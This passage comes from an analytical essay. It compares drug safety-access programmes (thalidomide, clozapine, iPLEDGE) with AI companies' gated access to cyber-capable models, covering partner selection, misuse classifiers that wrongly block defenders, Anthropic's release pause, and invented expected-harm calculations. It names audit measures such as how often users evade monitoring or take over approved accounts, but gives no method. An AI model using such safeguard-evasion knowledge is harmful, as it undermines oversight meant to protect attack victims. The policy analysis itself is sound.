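Anthropic gave access to Google, which develops rival models, so it did not shut out every competitor. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. A small security firm that competes with those two had no access to the same model, though it could apply for reduced filtering on Anthropic's less powerful ones. This does not show that Anthropic meant to favour its business partners. It said it chose organisations whose failure would harm the most people, and those are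 naturally large companies. Large companies are also the customers AI companies most want, so the list of partners does not reveal which reason mattered more.

The model cost partners $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits made early use free or cheap for many defenders. They also let potential customers build their work around Anthropic's model, and they cost the company less than their face value if its prices include a profit.

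The first group excluded most of the world's hospitals, utilities and small software makers, and most organisations abroad. The US government, rather than Anthropic, made some of the later exclusions. After its June export order, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). When the government relaxed the order later that month, it cleared over 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*).

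Higgins of IT Brew quoted a critic, Ji, who asked whether AI companies should be "able to set the terms of the partnerships and invite people in". Governments and industry have traditionally organised cybersecurity cooperation together. A company that chooses the participants gains influence over that cooperation even if it chooses fairly.

### Whether the safety claims are marketing

RUSI notes that some people saw the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very capable. RUSI traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it might be used for disinformation, and thinks that genuine concern and a wish to impress investors have long coexisted in these companies. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, makes the less cynical argument that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to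 safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, accuses the company of refusing openness and competition.

Mythos found thousands of real software flaws, so the claim that it was just hype is wrong. In open-source software alone, it flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Anthropic reported in May that experts, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% deserved that rating. By October, partners and Anthropic's own scans had found more than 33,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Claims Journal.

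A company can also have a commercial motive for restricting access even when the danger is real. Celgene's reasons for withholding samples sounded convincing because thalidomide had injured children. Thompson's charge is harder to dismiss than the talk of a stunt, because people who sincerely believe their company is the safest may not notice when a safety decision also suits its business.

A related complaint is that safety rules protect big companies. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that "paperwork favors the powerful" because large firms can pay for lawyers and wait out delays, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. It is criticising government approval of models, and it accepts that defenders should get powerful tools early. The same argument applies to a private application form, although there the favoured firms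 are large customers, not large AI developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have less power than Celgene had to keep rivals out. A generic maker could not get approval without Celgene's capsules, but an AI developer can train a competing model without anyone's permission, and open-weight developers matched Mythos 5 within months. An independent evaluator who needs a company's model to test its safety claims may be a closer parallel to Mylan. RUSI reports that nobody has agreed how much access such evaluators should get, and that some security researchers don't know what kind of access a company has given them. An AI company could cite security to withhold a model from a critic, who would have no law like the CREATES Act to invoke.

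### Whether the programmes admit too many customers

Before any of the 2026 programmes existed, Kembery and Reed (2024) noted in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that a company might instead prefer looser access because it brings in more paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users.

Access has grown quickly. Anthropic went from about 50 chosen organisations in April to open applications in October, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both companies present wider access as a benefit to defenders, and Anthropic describes it as a step towards making "all software more secure". That is a fair answer to the complaint about exclusion, but each new admission also brings in revenue, so growth alone does not prove that the companies are motivated by the public interest.

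There is little evidence so far that either company has lowered its standards to gain customers. Both would suffer badly if an approved customer carried out a major attack. Given the thalidomide record, less visible decisions seem worth examining, such as how readily a company exempts a large customer from keeping records, or how long it takes to suspend one that pays well. Neither company publishes figures on these decisions.

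### What could limit the conflict of interest

Kembery and Reed proposed that AI companies commit in advance to published access policies. A company would test what each kind of user could do with each kind of access, and state the conditions under which it would grant or withdraw access. It is harder for a company to favour a particular customer when it has written the rules before knowing whom they will affect. RUSI suggests starting with a shared vocabulary and published criteria for "trusted" status, since formal standards take years.

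The table compares what existed by early December 2026. The pairing of drug rules with AI rules is an inference.

| Safeguard | Drug programmes | AI cyber programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, with FDA approval | Yes, but each company writes its own |
| Appeal to someone other than the seller | Manufacturers can take some disputes to a government board, patients can't | None |
| Outside reviewer | FDA judges a generic maker's safety plan | US government joins the vetting for Anthropic's top tier only |
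| System shared by competing sellers | Yes, for example iPLEDGE | None |
| Duty to supply once an outsider has approved | Yes, for test samples under CREATES | None |

A shared system would let a small security firm prove its identity and skills once, and would make it harder for one company to keep out a customer's rival. It would also concentrate power, because an applicant it wrongly refused would lose access everywhere. RUSI names several bodies that could develop common standards, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

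Competition law complicates such cooperation. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Agreeing on how to check customers is very different from agreeing to slow down, but lawyers may still hesitate over a shared list of people whom competitors refuse to serve. Drug companies run shared programmes because a statute requires them to, but AI companies are under no such requirement.

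A narrower reform could follow the CREATES Act. An outside body could decide whether an evaluator or security firm has adequate safeguards, and the AI company would then have to offer access within a fixed time and on its usual terms. This would impose more on the company than the drug law does on drugmakers, because that law compels the sale of a limited quantity for testing, while a model can keep producing exploits for as long as the customer has access. The company would therefore need the right to suspend a customer for misuse, and would have to give the outside body its reasons.

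## Costs to legitimate users and the decision to relax restrictions

Safety checks also burden people who follow the rules. A patient can relapse while a pharmacy waits for an authorisation, and a filter can block an answer a security team needs by misclassifying its work as an attack. Clozapine is the best case for studying when to relax such checks. The FDA approved it in 1989 under strict conditions, loosened them in stages and ended the safety programme in June 2025.

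### Clozapine's benefits and its main danger

Roughly a fifth to a third of people with schizophrenia stay ill after trying at least two other drugs. Clozapine is the only medicine the FDA has approved for them. A 2024 FDA briefing document describes the trial behind the approval, in which all the patients had already tried at least three antipsychotics. After six weeks, 30% of those on clozapine had improved substantially, compared with 4% on an older drug.

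Clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour, which matters because about 5% of people with schizophrenia die by suicide. In a trial of 956 patients at high risk, within two years 24% of those taking clozapine made a serious suicide attempt or needed hospital care to prevent one, compared with 32% of those taking olanzapine, another antipsychotic.

Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, which older sources call agranulocytosis. Neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, fall below 500 per microlitre of blood, and an ordinary infection can then kill. The problem was discovered in Finland in 1975. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* reports ten cases, seven of them fatal, among about 3,000 Finnish patients. Some accounts give 17 cases because they include milder drops in neutrophil count. The drug was taken off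 the market and later returned with strict blood monitoring.

By the end of 1986, doctors worldwide had reported 112 cases, and 35% of those patients had died. In American trials, 15 of 1,743 patients developed the condition, which gave an estimated risk of 1.3% in the first year.

### No blood, no drug

Blood tests could make clozapine safer because white cells usually fall gradually, often over several weeks. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) cites experience from the 1970s in which as many as half the patients died when doctors found the drop only after an infection had begun, but none died if a blood test revealed it first and the patient stopped the drug at once.

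The FDA therefore required the manufacturer to run a registry with the rule "no blood, no drug". Before treatment, registry staff checked that the patient had never had this reaction to clozapine, since a second episode tended to come faster and be worse. The patient also needed a white-cell count above 3,500 per microlitre. The patient then gave blood every week, and the pharmacist released seven days' supply only with a current count. If the count fell below 3,000, the doctor had to interrupt treatment. If it fell below 2,000, the patient could never take clozapine again. Registry staff also searched the records for missing counts and could remove doctors and pharmacists who broke the rules.

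This was a stronger check than thalidomide's contraception rules because it measured the harm itself and did not depend on anybody's honesty. *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths* reports that about 97% of treatment teams complied well in the first five years. It also reports that the registry turned down 28 patients before treatment and cleared 15 of them after seeing more data. More than half the refusals were therefore wrong or premature, though 28 is a tiny number compared with almost 100,000 patients. The count leaves out anyone whose doctor never applied because of the paperwork.

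### How many deaths the registry prevented

Between February 1990 and December 1994, 99,502 Americans took clozapine through the registry. Honigfeld and colleagues found 382 cases of severe neutropenia (0.38%) and 12 deaths. They had expected 995 cases and as many as 149 deaths, based on rates from before the registry existed.

The comparison is weak because no group of patients took clozapine without the registry in the same years. The expected deaths depend on a fatality rate taken from data on mianserin, an antidepressant. The article gives that rate as about 20%, but its 149 expected deaths are only 15% of the 995 expected cases. Novartis, which sold clozapine, also funded the article and had employed most of its authors.

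Mild falls in white cells were as common as before, at about 3%, but severe ones were rarer, so Honigfeld and colleagues argued that the tests had stopped mild falls from becoming severe. A statement by European specialists, *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, casts doubt on this by citing an analysis of 108 studies in which severe neutropenia was equally common before and after monitoring began in 1990. If that is right, the tests didn't prevent the condition, but they could still have prevented deaths by letting doctors stop the drug before an infection took hold.

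The share of reported cases that ended in death fell from 35% to 3% by 1997. Part of that fall is probably only apparent, because weekly tests also find brief collapses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which adds survivors to the count. Deaths per patient treated, a measure that avoids this problem, were about one in 8,300 under the American registry and one in 430 in Finland before monitoring. The Finnish outbreak may have been unusually bad, since estimates of the risk elsewhere were far lower at the time, but so large a difference would be hard to explain without the testing.

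The FDA also concluded in 2024 that monitoring had reduced deaths, but this finding did not show whether doctors would have tested their patients without a registry to enforce testing.

### Looser rules for long-term patients

Novartis analysed the registry's records of 96,821 American patients in 1997 and found that severe neutropenia was most common in the first six months, at 8.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years, with a peak in the third month. The rate fell to 0.7 between six months and two years, and to 0.2 after three and a half years. Novartis predicted an overall rate of 3.6 if testing stopped after six months, similar to the rates for two other drugs that doctors could prescribe without compulsory blood tests.

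An FDA committee recommended making the tests optional after the first year. The agency was more cautious and loosened the rules in steps.

| Year | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1989 | A blood test every week for as long as treatment lasts |
| 1998 | Every two weeks after six months |
| 2005 | Every four weeks after a year |
| 2015 | Lower limits for interrupting treatment, and patients may restart after severe neutropenia |
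| 2025 | Same schedule recommended, but no registry and no proof of a test before dispensing |

The 2015 change also corrected an error in the original limits. Between 20% and 50% of people of African descent, and some people of Middle Eastern descent, have naturally low but harmless neutrophil counts. For 26 years, the limits didn't account for this and kept many Black patients off clozapine even though it posed no special risk to them.

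### A registry that could not cope

By 2008 there were six clozapine registries. In 2015 the FDA merged them into a single REMS, which took over the records of 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patients. The website had technical faults, callers waited a long time, and many patients' treatment was disrupted. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would get no clozapine if the system required a current blood test on record. Some of those patients had probably been tested without their doctors entering the result. The FDA chose not to enforce the requirement.

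A second change, moving the registry to a new contractor in November 2021, also went badly. Every prescriber, pharmacy and patient had to enrol again because the old data contained duplicates and gaps. Three days after the launch, the American Psychiatric Nurses Association published a letter reporting that callers waited between 4 and 7.5 hours and fax lines were busy all day (APNA, 2021). The letter also described a hospital system that had enrolled but still could not order the drug and had four days' supply left. The FDA suspended the main checks that month, but acknowledged in December that patients were still having trouble getting clozapine (FDA, 2021).

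Interrupting clozapine treatment is dangerous. A patient who stops suddenly can quickly become psychotic again. After a gap in treatment, the dose has to start low because a full dose could cause fainting or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

The FDA at first told its advisers that fully enforcing the clozapine programme's conditions could withhold or delay treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) replaced that estimate with a count of 64,208 patients who had received the drug through exceptions, which let pharmacists dispense it without meeting every condition. The count shows how heavily the programme relied on exceptions, but it can't be used to tell how many patients would have gone without clozapine, because some doctors would have completed the forms if forced to.

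### Patients who never started

Far fewer people take clozapine than could benefit from it. Pharmacies dispensed it to just under 148,000 Americans in 2023, while the FDA estimates that between 814,000 and 1.2 million have schizophrenia that resists other treatment. In a study of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, doctors started clozapine in 5.5% of the almost 80,000 treatment episodes that met the criteria for treatment resistance.

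The registry was only one reason some doctors avoided prescribing clozapine. The drug can also cause seizures, inflammation of the heart muscle, blocked bowels and severe weight gain, and many psychiatrists have little experience with it. In a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed clozapine, almost 60% agreed that the REMS had delayed treatment for their patients, and 34% agreed that insurance problems often did. Yet 77% thought the blood tests were clinically necessary, and about two-thirds thought the good points of the certification process outweighed the bad. The survey left out doctors who had never prescribed clozapine, who may be the ones the paperwork deterred.

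### The vote to end the programme

Because the testing rules were weakly enforced for years, the FDA could see what happened when doctors tested less than required. Doctors were supposed to test new patients about four times a month, but two studies of insurance claims found medians of 2.1 and 3.1 tests. Only about 63% of patients had a recorded test in the month before starting treatment. The FDA's studies still found very few deaths.

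The best data came from the Veterans Affairs health system, which could match prescriptions with laboratory results. An addendum from FDA (2024) reports on 6,488 people who started clozapine there between late 1999 and 2023. About 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year. The neutropenia definitely caused one death and may have contributed to another. Around 70% of patients seem to have had weekly tests most of the time in the first six months. The patients were mostly older men, and the health system had its own clozapine registry, so the results can't show what happens without any supervision.

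Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on 19 November 2024 and heard 29 public speakers. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), members voted 14–1 that safe use did not require doctors to document blood results, and pharmacists to verify them, through the REMS. They also voted 14–1 that safe use did not require the REMS training.

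Most panel members expected doctors to keep testing patients without being required to, as they already did with some cancer drugs. Others thought some patients would miss tests but considered untreated schizophrenia the greater danger. Several complained that the programme's focus on neutropenia could distract doctors from clozapine's other serious effects. Psychiatric News (2024) quoted the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, a panel member, who hoped for ways to support monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach".

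The dissenter in the first vote wanted to keep a simpler check for the first 18 weeks, with an exception for patients who would otherwise go without the drug. The proposal had some logic, because 84% of severe cases occurred in those weeks, according to the European specialists' figures. But it would have meant keeping a registry that had already failed twice.

The FDA followed the majority and announced on 24 February 2025 that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the REMS, which formally ended on 13 June (FDA, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The agency still warns that clozapine's risk remains and recommends the same schedule of tests. It argued that the programme could be removed because doctors now understood the risk, the label and a new patient guide were enough to manage it, and the programme could keep patients from treatment.

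This reasoning has a gap, because the FDA admitted it did not know how much the REMS had contributed to testing. Few deaths despite missed tests could mean that the programme was unnecessary, or that even weakly enforced rules had kept testing frequent enough. The stronger argument for removal is the number of people who were going without the drug.

de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui‐Furukori (2026), in *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed*, put numbers on a similar choice. They estimate that 10,000 more prescriptions in Japan might prevent up to 400 suicides and cause one death from severe neutropenia. The 400 looks high. If 5% of people with schizophrenia die by suicide, 10,000 patients would include about 500 such deaths, and clozapine would have to prevent four-fifths of them. Even a small fraction of that benefit would outweigh one death. But one death in 10,000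 is close to the rate under regular monitoring, so the calculation holds only if patients keep having their blood tested.

### What has happened since the removal

*Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness. New clozapine prescriptions averaged 9.9 per 10,000 patients per month before March 2025 and 15.0 afterwards. The rate climbed gradually after the FDA's announcement, reaching 26.5 in April 2026. The share of patients with a clozapine prescription rose from 6% to 7%.

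The number of people starting clozapine fell from 154 a month to 140. The rate rose only because the number of patients in the calculation fell much faster, by about 40% judging from the averages. If the patients who disappeared from the records were mostly people who needed little hospital care, the rate could have risen even if no doctor prescribed differently. The results are consistent with slowly improving access but don't establish it.

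Preusch and colleagues also cite a survey of 155 advanced practice psychiatric nurses, of whom only 20.5% thought they were likely to prescribe clozapine after the change. This is unsurprising, since the blood tests and side effects remain.

The study did not count cases of severe neutropenia, so it can't show whether the removal was safe. An answer will probably take time. About 2,000 patients in these records started clozapine in the 14 months after the change. At the Veterans Affairs rate, about eight of them would develop severe neutropenia within a year, and probably none would die of it. A rise to 12 cases could easily be due to chance.

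The evidence on long-term patients is better. *The Safety of 12‐Weekly Monitoring of Neutrophil Count in Long‐Term Clozapine Patients* followed 1,025 people tested only every 12 weeks. None developed severe neutropenia in 3,366 patient-years. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 per 1,000 patient-years, and all of them had already tolerated the drug for some time. The study supports less frequent testing in later years but not in the first few months, when most cases occur.

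### The isotretinoin lockout

iPLEDGE, the isotretinoin programme, had its own breakdown when it moved to a new platform in December 2021 and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not get into their accounts. The AAD, the American Academy of Dermatology, was still pressing for repairs in 2022. The manufacturers replied that upgrades could take six months to a year, because the FDA had to approve them before the contractor could start.

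The dermatologists also wanted to end the 19-day lockout. A woman who could become pregnant had seven days to collect her isotretinoin after a pregnancy test. If she missed the first window, perhaps because her insurer was slow, she had to wait 19 days before trying again. The wait was meant to catch very recent conceptions, which a test repeated at once could miss, but it also delayed treatment for many women who were not pregnant.

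The FDA told the manufacturers in November 2023 that the rules should change, and approved the new ones on 9 February 2026. FDA (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Patients may take pregnancy tests at home during and after treatment if the doctor allows it.
- A woman who misses the seven-day window can repeat the test immediately.
- Doctors no longer have to document monthly counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant.

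Tests before the first dose must still take place in a medical setting. According to Dermatology Times' *FDA Updates iPLEDGE REMS with New Modifications for Pregnancy Testing* (2026), home testing should help patients who live in rural areas or lack transport. The new rules took effect in August 2026, 180 days after approval and about four years after the dermatologists' complaints.

The FDA kept the pregnancy tests that had prevented the most exposures and relaxed the requirements for those that usually came back positive too late to prevent exposure, although it had little evidence on home testing.

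### Blocked requests and excluded researchers

A misuse classifier can mistakenly let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one. A company can make either mistake less common by changing how suspicious a request must look before it is blocked, but with the same classifier, the other mistake will become more common. The FDA faced a similar choice when it set the white-cell count at which clozapine patients had to stop treatment.

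van de Meer, the German security blogger, ran into Claude's cyber filter several times while tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. He had nothing offensive in mind. Work like this can look like attack research, because a crash sometimes reveals a flaw that an attacker could use. A block cost him less than a refused refill costs a clozapine patient, since a weaker model could take over. He also supports the restriction and would have worried if there had been none.

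The blogger also points out that approval belongs to an organisation's account rather than to a person, so a researcher whose private account is approved still meets the filters at work until the employer's administrator applies. His experience alone can't show how common wrongful blocking is, and the notice he received said that mistaken flags occur but didn't give a rate.

OpenAI's August figures on refusals don't give a rate of wrongful blocking either, because the requests in that test were deliberately sensitive and a refusal was not necessarily a mistake. To measure that rate, a company would have to sample the ordinary work of known defenders and report how much of it the filter blocked.

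Waiting times are also hard to judge from outside. Anthropic publishes targets for its decisions and admits that red-team applications are taking longer, but the median wait and the number of applicants refused and later approved would be more useful. Such a report could be as simple as the clozapine registry's count of 28 refusals and 15 reversals.

Individuals face a firmer limit, because both companies normally reserve their higher tiers for organisations. That excludes freelance researchers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, however skilled they are. An employer can supervise testers and answer for what they do, which gives the companies a reason for the rule. Like clozapine's old blood-count limits, though, the rule is easy to apply but can exclude people who pose no extra risk.

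Access still widened a great deal in 2026, but the filters also became stricter. According to the notice van de Meer received, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. A defender may therefore have access to more models than in the spring but get more refusals from the newest one.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. He explained that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the same essay, he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model.

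Overcautious filters mainly burden security workers and biologists, whereas the pause on general releases affects everyone who would have used the new models, most of whom have no interest in security or biology. Anthropic could have released the models with much stricter filters. It may have thought that this would block too much legitimate work, or that even the strictest filters would miss too many dangerous requests, but Amodei's explanation doesn't make clear which.

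The decision is evidence that Anthropic will not always widen access when doing so would make money, because delayed launches reduce its sales. But in his explanation, Amodei does not give an error rate for the classifiers or say what result would end the pause. Anthropic sets the standard, runs the test and decides whether it has passed. According to Johnson, outside evaluators including METR and SecureBio now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. If they could publish the classifiers' error rates, customers would not have to take Anthropic's word for them.

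### What evidence should come first

Before ending the clozapine programme, the FDA studied how often the harm it was meant to prevent occurred, whether doctors understood that harm, how often they tested patients when enforcement was weak, and how the programme burdened patients. It published the results and corrected a mistake in them. Outsiders could see the gaps in the evidence and challenge the findings at a public meeting.

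AI companies have no legal duty to do the same. The equivalent evidence, inferred from the drug case, would include how often approved users misuse their access, how many legitimate requests and applicants the company turns away, and what happens when it relaxes a filter for a small group. The companies publish evidence of benefit, such as the number of software flaws their partners have found, but little of the other evidence appears to be public.

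There are good reasons to ask for more evidence on misuse than the FDA had on neutropenia. A clozapine patient bears the risk and can weigh it against the illness, but the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk. The evidence on AI also goes out of date faster. Clozapine is the same molecule it was in 1989, so decades of records help predict what will happen to the next patient. AI companies release new models every few months, and a clean record with one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

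A company could relax a filter for a random half of its approved defenders and compare the two groups after a month. This would measure wrongful blocking well but misuse badly, because serious attacks by approved users are presumably rare and a single one could do great damage.

The harm from excessive caution is also harder to see. Clozapine's records included deaths from severe neutropenia but not suicides among people who never received the drug. Similarly, an AI company will probably hear about an attack carried out with its model, but not about a cyberattack on a hospital that a blocked defender might have prevented. Patients and their families helped make the missing clozapine cases visible. In Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS*, the psychiatrist Robert Cotes calls the stories they told at the 2024 meeting "instrumental" in the decision. Defenders blocked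 by the filters can send feedback to the company or apply again, but they have no such public hearing.

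## When controlled access justifies supplying a dangerous product

Thalidomide's return suggests that a company may morally supply a dangerous product if the benefit is large, no safer substitute will do, people understand the hazard, and controls make harm rare. This wording is a reconstruction, but it resembles a test the ethicist Norman Fost proposed at the 1997 workshop. According to NIH, Fost would have weighed how serious the woman's illness was, how likely thalidomide was to help, what else might work, how likely and severe the harm to a future child was, and how much the particular pregnancy mattered.

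Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares today's strongest AI models in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He adds that future systems may be more like nuclear materials. Few people would accept the controlled sale of nuclear materials to private customers, so whether controlled access justifies supplying an AI model depends largely on which comparison is right.

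### Testing the premises

Thalidomide's benefit was well established for leprosy complications, and the early cancer results were promising. The claim that no safer drug could replace it was more doubtful. WHO's *No Role for Thalidomide in Leprosy* argues that the steroid prednisolone controlled ENL, the painful leprosy reaction, better than thalidomide in controlled studies from the 1970s. It recommends clofazimine, which also treats the leprosy itself, for recurring reactions. It reports that almost all patients relapsed after stopping thalidomide and none did after clofazimine.

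The WHO statement gives no patient numbers, and Leo Yoder, in his long experience at the Carville hospital, found instead that thalidomide controlled ENL completely in most patients, with little or no prednisone. So the premise was open to dispute for the one disease the FDA had approved the drug for, but it was much stronger for myeloma patients who had relapsed after chemotherapy. WHO complained that companies were using leprosy as an "entry point" and said that doctors who wanted thalidomide for other diseases should argue for those uses directly. That seems right, because a benefit to leprosy patients doesn't justify giving the drug to anyone else.

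By 1998 researchers knew on which days of pregnancy thalidomide was dangerous and how quickly it left the body. They did not know how it damaged the fetus, and speakers at the workshop presented three competing theories. The timing mattered more than the mechanism for designing controls. The last premise, that controls make harm rare, fits the American records but not Brazil's.

In cybersecurity, the flaws that approved users have found are good evidence of AI's benefit. Whether a safer substitute exists depends on the job. A company that only wants to find flaws in its own code can use Anthropic's scanning service, which doesn't let customers give the model instructions. That service isn't enough for a red team that has to write exploits.

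Nobody outside the companies can tell whether their controls make harm rare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists what an audit would have to measure, including how often identity checks accept people they should reject, how often users evade monitoring and how often intruders take over approved accounts.

### What thalidomide survivors accepted

Randolph Warren, who led the Canadian survivors' association, at first opposed thalidomide's return. Down To Earth's *Return of the drug* (1995) quoted him as "outraged" by it. By 1997 he had accepted a temporary return because he feared smuggled thalidomide. His conditions included having survivors help write the training for doctors and pharmacists. His association also wanted the FDA to require a new application for each new disease.

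Warren never came to approve of the drug. "We will never accept a world with thalidomide in it," he wrote the day after the FDA's decision, according to The New York Review of Books. The Toronto Star's *Thalidomide Approval Alarms Victim* (1998) quoted him saying, "I feel like we pulled the fire alarm but no one left the building." These statements are consistent with his having helped design the safety rules, since someone can wish a product did not exist and still prefer a supervised supply to a hidden one.

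PR News' *Controversial drug manufacturer finds common ground* describes a six-hour meeting in Canada between Celgene and the association. At the survivors' insistence, Celgene put "Don't get pregnant" on the packaging, and a survivor, Giselle Cole, appeared in the video for patients. The two sides did not agree on a ban on off-label prescribing, stricter certification of doctors, a skull and crossbones on the label, or a healthcare fund for any children the drug injured in future. Of the survivors' requests, the ban and the fund would probably have cost Celgene the most.

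The Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada hardened its position as use of the drug grew. In 1998 it wanted Canada to approve thalidomide too, because open sale would be easier to monitor. By 2007 it wanted the drug to stay unlicensed, CBC News (2007) reported. The association took no position on treating leprosy or myeloma but worried that thalidomide was becoming a drug of first choice instead of last resort. Canada licensed it in 2010 for myeloma patients aged 65 or older, under a controlled programme. The association's *Thalidomide Today* still argues that doctors should prescribe such drugs only for conditions in which trials have proved their value.

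Some opponents reject any return of thalidomide. One, Berrisford, told the NZ Herald that they understood the desperation of people with cancer but could never accept the drug. Another worry is that safety programmes make a product respectable. Timmermans and Leiter (2000), in *The redemption of thalidomide*, argue that the standardised distribution system helped change thalidomide's image from a horror drug to a potential lifesaver. If so, survivors who improved the system also helped Celgene sell the drug, whether they wanted to or not.

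Thalidomide survivors could speak with some authority for children who did not yet exist. The published rules of the AI programmes give no similar role to people already harmed by cyberattacks, such as hospital patients who lost treatment. They might ask for things that neither the companies nor their customers would think of, as Warren did when he asked who would be responsible for new victims.

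### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

A woman taking thalidomide can accept the risk of nerve damage to herself, but a fetus is a third party that can't consent. It is an unusual third party because its mother usually wants it to be healthy, has a good deal of control over whether the drug reaches it, and will live with the consequences. Her own interests therefore give it some protection even when no doctor or pharmacist is watching.

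People attacked by an AI user have no such protection. The attacker wants to harm them or doesn't care whether they are harmed, and they may live in a country whose defenders cannot get the model. If a security tester who accepted Anthropic's terms attacks a hospital, its patients have not agreed to any terms.

Lack of consent alone doesn't settle whether access is justified. The same patients also benefit, without having been asked, when an approved defender repairs the hospital's software. Societies allow driving even though it endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. But people who impose a risk on others normally owe them reasonable precautions, and compensation when something goes wrong.

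Compensation was a weak point of thalidomide's return. At the 1997 workshop Thomas Bleakley, a lawyer for injured patients, spoke of the drug's "certain future victims" and warned that recent legal changes had sharply limited what they could recover. Frank Woodside, who defended manufacturers, said that companies with a risk-reduction programme would be well placed to fight such claims. If both were right, STEPS reduced the chance that a child would be injured but made it harder for an injured child to win damages. A fund set up in advance would have solved this problem. American survivors of the original disaster were still lobbying Washington for support in September 2024, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*.

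### How much harm a failure rate allows

The premise that controls make harm rare needs a number, and the number depends on how bad each failure is:

Expected harm = users × share of failures × harm per failure

A failure here means someone suffers harm despite the controls. The table applies the same failure rate to three products. All the figures are invented.

| Product | Users a year | Share of failures | Harm per failure | Expected harm a year |
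|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that causes birth defects | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 injured child | 10 injured children |
| AI model for cybersecurity | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2 million in damage | $20 million in damage |
| AI model for biology | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |

The biology figure is far too high, because most people who tried to make a pathogen would fail. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the expected harm would be 100 deaths a year. In practice, an epidemic would kill 100,000 people about once every thousand years, with no deaths in between.

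To keep the biology model's expected deaths to ten a year, no more than one user in 100 million could cause an epidemic. By the statistical rule used earlier for thalidomide's patient surveys, confirming that rate would take 300 million user-years without an epidemic, which nobody could observe. Five years with 10,000 users and no epidemic would show only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 17,000. A few years of records could test whether thalidomide's controls worked well enough, but a few years without an epidemic would be little evidence that controls against mass-casualty misuse did.

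One lapse in contraception affects one pregnancy, whereas a pathogen can spread from one victim to millions. Cyberattacks fall in between, because malicious software can also spread widely, but its victims can often restore their systems and install a patch.

### How much harm a gate prevents

The first formula counts the harm that remains despite the controls. A second one estimates what the gate achieves:

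Harm prevented = would-be misusers × (1 − share who get through) × (1 − share who could use a substitute) × harm each would do

These figures are also invented. For biology, the harm each misuser would do is an average that allows for the many who would fail.

| Case | Would-be misusers | Share who get through | Share who could use a substitute | Harm each would do | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
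| Cyber, no close rival | 100 | 10% | 40% | $2 million | $108 million |
| Cyber, open-weight rival | 100 | 10% | 95% | $2 million | $9 million |
| Biology, no close rival | 2 | 10% | 40% | 100 deaths | 108 deaths |
| Biology, open-weight rival | 2 | 10% | 95% | 100 deaths | 9 deaths |

Once an open-weight rival exists, stricter checks achieve little. If the cyber programme halved the share of misusers who got through, from 10% to 5%, it would prevent $9.5 million in damage instead of $9 million. The extra checks would still burden every honest applicant. In biology, even a small benefit might justify a lot of inconvenience, because it would mean lives saved.

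The formula can overstate a gate's benefit because it treats all misusers alike. Suppose that 90 of the 100 cyber attackers are amateurs who would each do $200,000 of damage, and ten are professionals who would each do $18.2 million. The average is still $2 million. If the gate stops every amateur and no professional, 10% get through, as before. If we ignore substitutes, the formula gives $180 million of prevented damage, but the true figure is $18 million. This could realistically happen, because professionals are probably better at passing identity checks and at finding other tools.

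In another respect, the formula may undervalue a gate, because it only accounts for whether a person gets through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models safeguards as a delay, so a novice who meets them makes the same requests in the same order but takes longer to get answers. A gate that everyone could eventually pass would still prevent some harm if people gave up before getting through.

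### Estimates with real data

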